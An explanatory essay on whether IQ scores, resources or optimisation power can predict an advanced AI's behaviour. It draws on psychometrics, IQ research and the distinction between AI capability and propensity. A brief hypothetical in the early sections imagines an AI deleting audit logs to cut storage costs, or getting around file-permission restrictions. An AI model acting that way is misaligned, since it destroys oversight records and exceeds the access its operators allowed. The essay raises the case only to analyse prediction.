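# Can IQ, resources or optimisation power predict what a more capable AI will do?

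## What would it take to predict an AI from a measure of its intelligence?

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a rough measure of how intelligent a system is or will become. Three measures are common. An intelligence quotient, or IQ, ranks a person's score on a set of mental puzzles against other people's. Resources are the money, computing power, equipment and labour that a system controls. Optimisation power measures, in bits, how small a target a system can hit among all possible outcomes. Each gives a number, or at least a ranking, which forecasters can easily turn into claims about how a more capable AI would behave.

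People take that step because nobody has observed an AI that outdoes people in every field, so anyone who wants to say something about one has to argue from quantities that can be measured in today's people and systems. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is about a similar idea. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes existing language models as far better than people at some things and poor at others that adults find basic, such as counting.

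### An AI and three facts about it

Suppose a company gives a forecaster only three facts about its new AI system. The system scored 145 on an IQ test for adults. It controls a budget of 10 million dollars to spend on computing time, data and contractors. Over the past year, it achieved ten of the twelve hard goals its operators set, including a faster layout for a computer chip and a delivery schedule that cut a haulier's fuel bill by a fifth.

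An AI that scores well on a puzzle test will probably do well on another version of the same test. To predict whether it can also draft a sound contract or notice that a customer is lying, a forecaster needs to know how performance on puzzles relates to performance on those tasks, which the score alone doesn't show.

An AI's budget limits what it can buy. If an hour on some processor costs two dollars, a system with ten million dollars can buy at most five million hours, and it can't carry out a plan that needs fifty million until it gets more money. The budget doesn't predict how well the system would use those hours, since systems of different ability can have the same budget.

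The system's record is probably the best guide to whether it will achieve the next goal of the same kind. But when it designs chip layouts or delivery schedules, it can easily test thousands of candidates in simulation and keep the best. Ten successes at those tasks are weak evidence about whether it can settle a labour dispute, where every attempt is public and can't be undone. The forecaster would also want to know how hard the goals were, meaning how often the same results would have come about with a less able system in charge, or with none.

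Suppose the operators give the system access to a firm's computers and tell it to cut costs, and it finds that the audit logs account for a tenth of the storage bill. A bare list of its successes, its score and its bank balance are some evidence of whether it could delete the logs, but they don't settle whether it would.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Researchers distinguish a system's capabilities, which are what it can do when it tries, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do when several actions are open to it. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) offer rating scales for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to conformity. They say that capabilities and task demands are not enough to explain or predict behaviour, and they think this is most obvious with AI agents that deal with people and with each other.

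The two also differ in their mathematics. Item response theory, a standard statistical model of test-taking, gives the probability that a test-taker of ability $\theta$ succeeds at a task of difficulty $b$ as

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $a$ sets how sharply success depends on ability. When ability equals difficulty the probability is one half, and from there it only rises. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, replaced this curve with a hill for propensities, by multiplying a rising curve and a falling one:

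$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_{low}))\,\sigma(a(b_{high} - \theta))$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the propensity, $b_{low}$ and $b_{high}$ mark the band within which a system is likely to succeed, and $A$ scales the curve's peak to one. Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50 per cent chance of 30 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of 500 dollars. The average payoffs are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so the middle option is best. A reckless system chooses the 500 and a timid one takes the 10, though both may be able to work out the averages. If $b_{high}$ goes to infinity, the falling curve flattens out at one, which leaves the ordinary capability model.

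Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tried this on twelve language models. They wrote questions easy enough that ability would not limit the answers, and gave each model instructions that pushed it towards one pole or the other, in seven grades. For most combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the grade in the instruction and the propensity in the answers was 0.9 or higher (one model hardly moved on introversion, at 0.12). Without any instruction, the models differed widely. On a scale from −3 to +3 for risk aversion, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, which is extreme risk-seeking, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored +1.10. This matters for predicting conduct from ability, because the same model, with the same training, can sit almost anywhere on these scales depending on a few sentences of instruction. The results don't settle whether capability and propensity tend to move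 together across models, which can only be learned by observation.

### Intelligence and its stand-ins

None of the three facts about the imagined system is its intelligence. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it similarly. Nobody can measure this ability directly, because nobody can list all the goals and environments, let alone test a system on them. So people use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one they care about. An IQ score is a proxy for intelligence, just as exam results are a proxy for how well a school teaches.

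In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, his 2008 reply to the economist Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated how a proxy can mislead. He imagined the Wright brothers building their aeroplane with the help of a "Fly-Q" test, standardised on the average pigeon, with marks for wingspan and manoeuvring. Such a test might rank pigeons very well, but an aircraft designer needs to know about lift. Yudkowsky wanted a definition of intelligence that, like lift, isn't tied to any one species, and he proposed one based on optimisation power. He acknowledged that nobody can measure optimisation power on a real-world problem. He treated resources as an input, so that of two minds with equal resources, the one that gets better results is the more intelligent.

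Chilson and Schwitzgebel object more generally to measuring intelligence with any single number. Producing one requires sorting all tasks into types, deciding how much each type counts, and adding up the results. One scheme might score a system at 3.56, while another, about as plausible, might give it a very different score. They are surely right that no scheme is the true one, but the numbers may still be useful for prediction. A consumer price index also depends on debatable weights, and economists forecast with it anyway. If systems that are better at one type of task tend to be better at the others, most choices of weights will rank them in much the same order. Human abilities follow this pattern to a degree, which psychologists summarise as a general factor. If AI abilities don't, a single number will leave out which types of task a system does well, and a forecaster needs to know that.

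### Order, differences and ratios

Suppose that successive versions of a model score 100, 120 and 140. The type of scale determines whether the scores show that the two gains were equal, or that the last version is 40 per cent more intelligent than the first. The usual classification of scales comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*.

An ordinal scale gives only the order of the things it ranks. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which. *From Ordinality to Quantity* shows that the steps between ranks are very unequal by comparing them with Vickers hardness, which a machine measures by pressing a point into the material. The first four Mohs ranks all fall below 500 on the Vickers scale, while the last three are about 500 apart.

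On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. For example, the gap from 1900 to 1950 equals the gap from 1950 to 2000, but the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000, because the calendar's starting point is a convention. Celsius is also an interval scale, so an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from a true zero, the two objects are at about 333 and 303, so the hotter one is about a tenth hotter. Kelvin, length, weight and counts are ratio scales, on which one value can meaningfully be twice another.

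Stevens distinguishes types of scale by how the numbers can be changed without losing information. A ratio scale allows multiplication by a constant, as in converting inches to centimetres. An interval scale also allows adding a constant. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order. So if the model's scores are ordinal, 100, 120 and 140 could be replaced by 100, 101 and 900 without losing information, but a trend line through the new numbers would give a very different forecast.

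Stevens thought psychologists assess intelligence on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones. Strictly speaking, he ruled out drawing straight lines between ordinal values, but he saw no point in banning the related practice of averaging them, since it often led to useful results. A more recent paper, *On Measurement Scales*, goes further and argues that the distinction between ordinal and interval is too blunt to guide practice. That seems fair for comparisons among people. But Stevens also said psychologists can usually do without a true zero because the differences between people are small compared with the amount of the attribute they all have, much as everyday temperatures lie in a small band far above absolute zero. That reason doesn't apply to an AI well outside the human range.

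Unlike IQ, money and bits of optimisation power have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one amount is twice another. But the ratio between two sums of money doesn't give the ratio between their effects. Twenty million dollars buys twice as much computing time as ten million, and may bring a system no closer to a proof.

### Inside and outside the observed cases

A proxy normally rests on a correlation found in one population, and it can fail in another population that lacks the conditions behind that correlation. In a forest with cold winters, the number of rings in a trunk gives the tree's age because growth slows every winter. Many trees in tropical forests without marked seasons form no yearly rings, so a forester who counts rings there will get the age wrong.

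The link between solving puzzles and wider ability must also depend on something, perhaps on what people who take IQ tests share: brains of the same general build, a childhood and usually some schooling. An AI may have reached the same score by training on an enormous number of puzzles. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that puzzle-solving may go with some broader ability "in one species", but deny that this justifies any conclusion about a non-human with a high score. Yudkowsky made a similar remark about the market value of IQ: the data cover differences among humans, and nobody would use them to justify hiring a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. Language models learn from human writing, so some of the human pattern might carry over to them, but someone would have to test whether it does.

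It also matters whether an estimate falls among observed cases (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation). A child who is 110 centimetres tall at five and 140 at ten was probably close to 125 at seven and a half, but extending the same line to age thirty gives a height of 2.6 metres. Predicting from the imagined AI's score of 145 involves extrapolation because the AI is a new kind of test-taker, even though plenty of people have scored above and below 145. A score of 300 would also be outside the range of observed scores.

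Romero-Alvarado and colleagues provide a little evidence on how well predictions work outside the sample. They trained a program to predict whether a given model would answer each question correctly. One version used ratings of the abilities that each question demands, and the other also used ratings of propensities. On new questions from exams already in the training data, the extra ratings made no detectable difference. On an exam new to the program, they improved its predictions for 10 of the 12 models, by 0.019 on average on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain is modest, and an unfamiliar exam is a very mild extrapolation compared with an AI beyond human ability, but the result suggests that knowledge of propensities helps most where the forecaster has the fewest similar cases.

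### The chain from score to behaviour

A prediction that starts from a test score and ends with behaviour has three links to complete:

1. from the score to an ability;
2. from the ability, plus resources, to the outcomes that the system could achieve;
3. from those outcomes, plus the system's goals, to what it does.

A test score can understate or overstate an AI's ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. A clumsy prompt can hide a system's competence, and test answers in the training data can let a system perform well with little competence. Since a system can fail at a task despite having the competence, an odd blunder on one task is poor evidence that it lacks ability in general.

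A forecaster next needs to know the system's circumstances. A system that knows how to delete a log cannot do so without permission to change the files, unless it finds a way around the restriction, which the 10 million dollars might help it do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats an enabling deployment environment as a separate factor, alongside capabilities, in its discussion of how people might lose control of AI systems. The record of ten goals out of twelve already reflects ability and resources working together, so a forecaster who has such a record can skip the test score, provided that the system will work under similar conditions.

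The system could then delete the logs, compress them, leave them alone or ask somebody. Which it does depends on its goals and propensities, and these can't be inferred from how much ability or money it has. Official guidance has begun to reflect this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that risk assessments cover whether systems have a capability that could undermine human control, and also how often and why they use it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI also has developers examine propensities, in addition to capabilities, as a source of risk. If the forecaster knows a very able system's goal, its results can be easier to predict than its individual moves, a situation called Vingean uncertainty.

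Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each of the three links, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 51 per cent sure that all three hold.

One could try to avoid the chain by recording the scores and conduct of many AI systems and fitting a curve that predicts conduct from scores. Insurers do something like this when they predict accidents from drivers' ages, without a theory of how any driver thinks. The method works as long as new cases resemble the earlier ones. For an AI more capable than all its predecessors, the forecaster needs some reason to think the curve continues, and any such reason will be a claim about ability, resources or goals.

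## What does an IQ score predict about people?

Since the early twentieth century, psychologists and sociologists have tracked the schooling, jobs and earnings of people who took IQ tests, so IQ has a much longer record as a predictor than any measure of AI.

### From answers to a score

An IQ test is a battery of short subtests. One may ask for the meanings of words, another for the next number in a series, a third for a string of digits repeated backwards. The tester adds up the marks, but the total means little until there is something to compare it with. The publisher therefore first gives the test to a large sample of people who resemble the general population, a step called norming. A new test-taker's total then becomes a rank within that sample, and the rank becomes a position on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15:

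$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the norming sample that scored lower, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that share into standard deviations above or below the mean. Suppose someone gets 46 out of 60 questions right, and 84 per cent of the sample got fewer. On a bell curve, 84 per cent of cases lie below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so the score is 115. A score of 145, like that of the AI imagined earlier, is three standard deviations above the mean, and about one person in 740 scores higher.

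The mean of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions. The General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service studied for decades, uses a standard deviation of 20, so a score of 120 on its scale is the same rank as 115 on most others. The bell shape also comes from converting raw scores to IQ scores and isn't a finding about minds. Someone might need five more correct answers to go from 100 to 115 and another nine to go from 115 to 130, and nobody could tell that from the IQ scores.

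A person's score also varies from one sitting of a test to the next. Researchers measure how closely the two sets of scores are related with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together along a perfect straight line, and 0 means that a straight line through the data doesn't help predict one from the other. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) uses .83 as the typical correlation between two sittings of an ability test about six months apart. With that correlation, roughly a quarter of people would score at least ten points higher or lower the second time.

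### The general factor

Adding up marks for vocabulary and digit memory makes sense only if the two are related. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who are better at one mental task tend to be better at the rest. John Carroll found the same pattern across 460 data sets in 1993. Clearer Thinking, a non-profit project that sells its own cognitive test, tested 3,691 people on 62 tasks, including riddles, games and some that its staff had just invented. Nearly every task correlated positively with nearly every other.

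A small invented example shows how a general factor comes out of such data. Four subtests have these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Number series | Block patterns | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | .56 | .48 | .40 |
| Number series | .56 | 1 | .42 | .35 |
| Block patterns | .48 | .42 | 1 | .30 |
| Digit memory | .40 | .35 | .30 | 1 |

Assume that the subtests have only one thing in common, a factor called $g$, and write $\lambda_i$ for the correlation of subtest $i$ with it (its loading). Then the correlation between any two subtests should be the product of their loadings, $r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$. To find the loading for vocabulary, multiply its correlations with number series and block patterns, and divide by the correlation between those two, so that their own loadings cancel:

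$$\lambda_{vocab}^2 = \frac{.56 \times .48}{.42} = .64, \qquad \lambda_{vocab} = .8$$

Using digit memory in place of block patterns gives $.56 \times .40 / .35$, which is .64 again. This agreement is evidence that one factor is enough, because a second shared ability would usually make the two answers differ. The other loadings are .7, .6 and .5. Squaring a loading gives the share of that subtest's variance (its spread, squared) that goes with the factor, and the average over the four subtests is 44 per cent. The rest is particular to each subtest or is error. Real tables never fit this neatly, so a computer finds the loadings that fit best overall. Clearer Thinking used a related method, which finds the weighted average of all the tasks that captures the most variance, and got 45 per cent.

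Spearman thought the factor was a kind of mental energy that people have in different amounts, but the correlations alone don't establish that. Strenze describes a rival explanation, in which some children grow up in safe, healthy and stimulating homes that prepare them for every kind of test. The psychologists Kovacs and Conway suggest that different tasks may use overlapping sets of mental processes. Overlap alone could produce correlations between tests. If the mind had ten unrelated processes and each test drew equally on six of them, any two tests would share at least two processes, so their correlation would be at least one third, even if no process played a part in every test.

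On all these accounts, someone who does well on five tests will probably do well on a sixth. The accounts differ on what happens when an ability changes. If Spearman was right, more mental energy should improve performance on every task, whereas on the overlap account a better working memory would help only with tasks that use working memory. So a forecaster can use the factor to predict performance without knowing what causes the factor, as long as nobody interferes with that cause.

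### Education, occupation and income

In a 2007 meta-analysis included in his dissertation, Strenze pooled earlier studies on whether IQ predicts success in later life. He used only studies that recorded people's success at least three years after testing them. Most participants had to be under 25 when tested and at least 20 at the follow-up. He excluded samples of only college students or only one firm's employees because their scores cover too narrow a range. After correcting for measurement error, he found correlations of .56 with level of education (59 samples, 84,828 people), .43 with occupational status (45 samples, 72,290 people) and .20 with income (31 samples, 58,758 people). The uncorrected averages were .48, .36 and .16, which are closer to what a forecaster with one real test score could expect.

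Take the .43 for occupation. Its square, .18, is the share of the variance in occupational status that IQ accounts for. The spread left over is

$$\sqrt{1 - .43^2} \approx .90$$

of the original spread. In other words, once the forecaster knows everybody's IQ, occupations still vary 90 per cent as much as before. A person with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the mean, so the best guess for their occupation is .86 standard deviations above average. With that much spread left over, about one such person in six would still end up in a job of below-average status.

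Income is harder to predict, and its correlation with IQ depends heavily on the age at which income is measured. The correlation was .01 for people in their early twenties and .27 for people in their early thirties, probably because many able people in their early twenties are still studying or have only just started work. These figures cover most of the range of ability but aren't a guide to the very top, which researchers have studied separately by following groups such as mathematically precocious children.

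Some sociologists think the link between IQ and success comes from family background rather than intelligence itself. Strenze checked this by comparing IQ with an index of parents' education, occupation and income. The index correlated .55 with people's own education, .38 with their occupation and .18 with their income. He argued that if IQ were only a stand-in for family advantages, the index should have predicted success clearly better than IQ did, and it didn't. Other studies have found that IQ still predicts success among people with similar parents. Family background also predicts success among people with similar IQs, so both seem to contribute.

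A third explanation is that high test scores themselves help people get into college and get jobs. American colleges have long admitted students partly on the SAT and ACT, which correlate strongly with IQ tests, and some employers use tests to choose whom to hire. Strenze found hardly any direct research on how much this adds to the correlations. A forecaster can't apply any such effect to an AI, because a high IQ score doesn't get an AI into university.

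### Job performance

For many years the standard figure for the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was .51, from a 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. It came from several hundred studies that compared workers' scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery with their supervisors' ratings. The raw correlation in those studies was .28, and two corrections raised it to .51.

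One correction allows for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and this noise makes any real relationship look weaker than it is. Hunter took the reliability of the ratings to be .60, and dividing .28 by the square root of .60 gives .36.

The other correction is for range restriction. Age predicts reading ability well across a whole primary school but hardly at all within one class, where everyone is about the same age. Likewise, if a firm hires only high scorers, its employees' scores will predict little about who performs best, even though the test would have been useful for choosing among the applicants. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how much more the applicants' scores varied than the employees'. Hunter didn't have the applicants' scores, so he pooled employees from many jobs and treated them as the applicants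 for each one. Their scores varied 1.5 times as much as those within a job, and the correction raised the correlation from .36 to .51.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues objected in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that the employers in these studies hadn't used the test to hire anyone. Most of the people tested already had the job. They had been hired through methods such as interviews and references, which could narrow the range of test scores only indirectly. To narrow it as much as Hunter assumed, those methods would have had to correlate .80 or more with the test, but the highest correlations the researchers could find were around .50. At .50, employees' scores vary at least 90 per cent as much as applicants' scores, unless the firm rejects at least nine applicants in ten. The researchers therefore dropped the correction. Combining the old studies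 with three other sets of data, they estimated the correlation between test scores and job performance at .31.

Some researchers dispute the revision. Ones and Viswesvaran, in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, argue that the correction is appropriate for studies of current employees. Critics also point out that studies of applicants and studies of employees have found about the same raw correlations, which would be odd if only the applicant studies had a restricted range. In 2006 Hunter, Schmidt and Le had argued that earlier reviews underestimated the correlation by about a quarter. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, accept that there has been overprediction, but attribute it to researchers using national norms when they should have used recent local applicants. In September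 2025 Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, defended the tests' continued use in hiring and admissions.

Sackett and colleagues make the stronger argument about Hunter's correction, which relied on a pool of applicants that no employer ever had. But making no correction treats range restriction as zero when it was probably just small, so .31 may be a little low for those studies. The raw correlations have also fallen, which the choice of correction can't explain. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reports a correlation of .16 before correction and .22 after. Employers may now sort applicants so thoroughly by their degrees that tests add less, though that is a guess.

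The estimates are easier to compare when expressed as the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher IQ score also does better on the outcome. If scores and outcomes both follow bell curves, this chance depends only on the correlation between them.

| Outcome and source | Correlation | Variance explained | Higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education (Strenze) | .56 | 31% | 69% of pairs |
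| Job performance (Schmidt and Hunter) | .51 | 26% | 67% |
| Occupation (Strenze) | .43 | 18% | 64% |
| Job performance (Sackett and colleagues) | .31 | 10% | 60% |
| Job performance, this century's studies | .22 | 5% | 57% |
| Income (Strenze) | .20 | 4% | 56% |

Getting 60 per cent of the pairs right is only ten points better than tossing a coin, but that advantage is more useful to someone who makes many decisions. At a correlation of .31, an employer that hires the top tenth of applicants by test score gets workers who perform, on average, about half a standard deviation better than workers picked at random. The gain depends on the workplace. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, stress that the correlation varies a lot between settings, and by their figures it would be below .13 in about one setting in ten.

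The correlation also depends on how researchers measure job performance. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, a 2023 reply to Sackett and colleagues, reports a correlation of .49 between mental ability and hands-on tests, in which workers carry out parts of the job under observation, and .27 between mental ability and supervisors' ratings. Both figures allow for unreliable measurement, and each comes from more than 3,000 people. Sackett and colleagues had objected that a hands-on test measures a worker's best performance rather than their typical performance. If they are right, mental ability predicts what people can do at work considerably better than what they ordinarily do. Supervisors may also give pleasant people higher ratings, so the gap may not purely reflect the difference between capability and propensity. Still, it is about what one would expect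 if effort and habits affect everyday work more than work done in front of an examiner.

### Conduct

Strenze also collected other researchers' meta-analyses of outcomes that have more to do with how people behave. Intelligence had a correlation of −.02 with counterproductive behaviour at work, such as theft and deliberate slacking (35 studies, 12,074 people), so test scores would be almost useless for predicting which employees will steal. Its correlation with reoffending among people with a criminal record was −.07 (32 studies, 21,369 people), which accounts for half of one per cent of the variance. Its correlation with needless procrastination was .03.

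IQ is linked to other kinds of conduct. People with higher scores do somewhat more voluntary work beyond their duties (.23), perhaps because it's easier to offer help with things one is good at. They are also slightly less likely to give in to persuasion (−.12). The reoffending figure covers only people who have already offended. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray found, in American data, that IQ predicted whether someone gets arrested at all better than parental background did, although critics said they had measured parental background badly.

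Personality questionnaires come closer than IQ tests to measuring propensities. Most score people on five traits, including conscientiousness and agreeableness, a tendency to be considerate and cooperative. Sackett and colleagues cite an average correlation of about .10 between ability and personality, or 1 per cent of the variance. The average may hide a stronger link with one trait and none with another, but a correlation this low still allows clever people to differ widely in how kind they are. In Clearer Thinking's data, the five traits together predicted almost every life outcome better than IQ did, and the two were about equal only for school and college grades. The comparison favours personality because it uses five scores against one, but personality couldn't have added much if it were largely a by-product of intelligence.

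A high IQ doesn't guarantee that someone will weigh evidence fairly, because people can reason skilfully in defence of what they already believe. An economist who favours a tax cut may find three real flaws in a study that counts against it, then accept without scrutiny a weaker study that supports it. Finding the flaws takes ability, but looking just as hard at the second study takes a willingness to be wrong, which psychologists call actively open-minded thinking. Clearer Thinking found a correlation of .43 between this trait and IQ among 670 people, which is far higher than the figures for misconduct but still leaves more than four fifths of the variance unexplained. Even that correlation may be too high. The same project found a correlation of −.42 between IQ and "pathological celebrity worship", which it measured with statements such as a willingness to do something illegal and dangerous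 if a favourite celebrity asked. Participants who click through a survey without reading will do badly on the puzzles and also agree with some very strange statements, so a few of them could inflate both correlations. Scales of open-mindedness also usually ask people to describe or endorse ways of thinking, so the economist might sincerely endorse open-mindedness and score well while still treating the two studies differently.

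An IQ score counts how often a test-taker gave the answer the publisher had chosen as correct, so the tests aren't built to measure what people want. Two accountants with IQs of 130 might both be able to design a fraud that an auditor would miss, but one commits the fraud while the other keeps the books for a food bank on Saturdays. An employer who gives a new accountant access to the company's bank account is relying on the fact that accountants rarely steal, and learning that the accountant has an IQ of 130 would barely change the employer's estimate of the risk.

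## What would an IQ far above the human range mean?

Hardly anyone in the studies of schooling, jobs and conduct had an IQ above 160. People who discuss advanced AI sometimes use much higher numbers, such as 300 or several thousand. An IQ score is a rank within a sample of people, so these numbers would have to stand for ranks too.

### How rare each score is

On a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, every score corresponds to a rarity. A score of 195 is 95 points above the mean, or 6.33 standard deviations. About 1.2 ten-billionths of the curve lies above that point, which is one person in 8.3 billion. The same arithmetic gives:

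| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | One person in | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 3 | 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 180 | 5.33 | 21 million | 390 |
| 195 | 6.33 | 8.3 billion | 1 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 76 billion | 0.1 |
| 300 | 13.33 | about 10⁴⁰ | effectively none |

Probably nobody alive has an IQ of 200. Scientific American's *When High IQs Hang Out* mentions the Grail Society, a club that had received no applications and claims to accept one person in 100 billion, which corresponds to an IQ just over 200.

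Existing IQ tests stop well short of scores above the human range. *What Does an IQ of 165 Mean*, by the psychologist Warne, notes that the standard scales of two leading tests, the WAIS-5 and the Stanford-Binet 5, end at 160. The norming sample for the WISC-V, a widely used children's test, had 2,200 children, and the best of 2,200 should score around 150. *What Does an IQ of 180 Mean*, an article by RIOT IQ, which sells its own test, reports that only 16 of them reached 150 on any of the test's composite scores. The publisher would have to test tens of millions of children to determine which performance deserves a 180 by counting how many children matched it.

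Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019) published a longer scale for the WISC-V in *Extended Norms*, at the request of an association for gifted children. Warne says in *What Does an IQ of 200 Mean* that the scale's composite scores go up to 210. The top of the scale can't come from counting how many children score that high, so it must be extrapolated from a curve beyond the sample.

The IQ formula gives an infinite score to any AI that outscores everyone in the norming sample, because the matching point on the bell curve is infinitely far to the right. A system slightly better than the best person would therefore get the same score as one that is vastly better.

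### Mental age

Scores of 200 and above appear in older records because early tests used a different formula. In his 1916 manual, the psychologist Lewis Terman calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age (the age at which the average child does equally well) by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. A ten-year-old who performs like a twenty-year-old therefore scores 200. Warne describes one such case, a girl known as "J" in a 1942 book by the psychologist Leta Hollingworth. The columnist Marilyn vos Savant's famous score of 228 came from a mental age of 22 years and 10 months at the age of ten.

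The ratio can't describe ability above the adult range. J was an extraordinary child, but her score meant that she performed like an ordinary adult very early. The formula stops making sense for adults because average performance stops rising with age. A thirty-year-old with a ratio of 200 would have to match the average sixty-year-old, who does no better on most subtests than the average thirty-year-old.

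Ratio IQ, which is mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, works no better for machines. If we count training time as age, an AI that took three months to train and performed like an average sixteen-year-old would have a ratio IQ of 6,400.

### An AI with an IQ of 6,455

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks what we would learn if we could somehow establish that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. He answers that we would have no idea what it could do. On the modern scale, that score is 424 standard deviations above the mean, and its rarity is one in a number with about 39,000 digits. (The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, a number with 81 digits.)

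Bostrom argues that IQ scores are informative only because researchers know how they correlate with outcomes people care about. Such data exist for scores like 90 and 130, but not for 6,455. Bostrom adds that an AI with that score might not even match a normal adult in general intelligence, because it might be a collection of special-purpose programs for solving test questions.

Bostrom slightly overstates the case, because the score would at least show that the AI is superb at test questions. But he is right that it wouldn't support any further prediction. His argument is only about what forecasters can infer from the score. He thinks an AI could be enormously more capable than any person, and he proposes to describe such an AI by whether it excels at particular tasks, including hacking, persuasion, technological research and long-range planning.

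Yudkowsky describes a "Fly-Q" test for aeroplanes, normed on pigeons. Suppose pigeons have an average wingspan of 65 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3. An aeroplane with a 12-metre wingspan is then 378 standard deviations above the mean, which gives it a wingspan score of 5,770 on an IQ scale. It might get the lowest possible score for landing on a branch. Whether the aeroplane will leave the ground depends on lift, weight and thrust, and these scores wouldn't help the Wright brothers predict it, even with data on thousands more pigeons.

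The analogy shows that a test can rank the members of one species well but leave out what matters for a machine. There could still be something general to measure, and Yudkowsky concluded from the analogy that there is, since lift applies equally to pigeons and aeroplanes.

### Differences among the very able

Both arguments are about machines, but among people there is good evidence that higher scores remain meaningful well above the point where most tests lose precision. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in the early 1970s, gave the SAT, a college entrance test for seventeen-year-olds, to children of twelve and thirteen. Children who would all have got nearly full marks on a test for their own age got very different scores on the SAT. The researchers then followed the high scorers for decades.

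In a study of children who scored in the top 1 per cent, those with the highest scores later earned more doctorates, patents and scientific publications than those with the lowest. This counts against the popular idea that extra ability makes no difference above some threshold, such as an IQ of 120. The top 1 per cent starts at an IQ of about 135, and the study's most selective group, about one child in 10,000, corresponds to 156. The results therefore suggest that the link between IQ and achievement continues for perhaps twenty or thirty points beyond the usual range, but they are not evidence about an IQ of 300.

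The physicist Stephen Hsu has argued that people far above the present range of intelligence are biologically possible. Thousands of genetic variants each seem to have a small effect on intelligence. If there were 10,000 of them, all with equal effects and each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, the number of favourable variants a person has would behave like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. The average would be 5,000 and the standard deviation 50, so a person with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average. Hsu doubted that IQ scores mean anything that high, but he was confident that such a person would be more capable than anyone who has ever lived.

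The calculation assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up. Thousands of variants also affect height, and a man 100 standard deviations taller than average would be almost nine metres tall, but his bones and heart would fail long before he reached that height. But breeders have taken maize and chickens many standard deviations beyond the plants and birds they started with. Hsu's argument makes it likely that people could be much more intelligent than the smartest living people, but it doesn't show how much more.

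Commenters on an internet forum disagreed about whether "IQ 300" means anything. One said it means only a rarity of one in 10⁴⁰. He thought that because skull size and the brain's energy supply limit human ability, someone with an IQ of 300 would be about the same as someone with an IQ of 250 or 10,000. Another replied that standard deviations would still be useful for describing a maize plant with more protein than any other. The first answered that protein is measured in grams, whereas IQ tests only rank people.

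A third commenter pointed out that some subtests do have natural units, such as milliseconds of reaction time or digits repeated backwards. Suppose people can repeat five digits backwards on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and digit memory correlates .5 with general ability. An IQ of 300 is 13.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the predicted digit memory is half as far above its own mean, at 6.7 standard deviations, or about 14 digits. Someone could test that prediction, so "IQ 300" can have content, but all of it comes from assuming that relationships found among ordinary people continue in a straight line.

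Spearman suspected that the general factor matters less among abler people, and there is some evidence that he was right. In 1989 the psychologists Detterman and Daniel found that subtests correlated considerably more strongly among low scorers than among high scorers. Later studies had mixed results, partly because a test that is too easy for the ablest people hides the differences between them and so weakens the correlations. A 2017 meta-analysis by Blum and Holling found a real but modest decline in the correlations as ability rises. If that decline continued at higher levels, a single score would leave out more and more about what someone is good at. The precocious children fit this pattern to some extent, since those who were much better at mathematics than at verbal tasks tended to go into science, and those with the reverse profile into the humanities.

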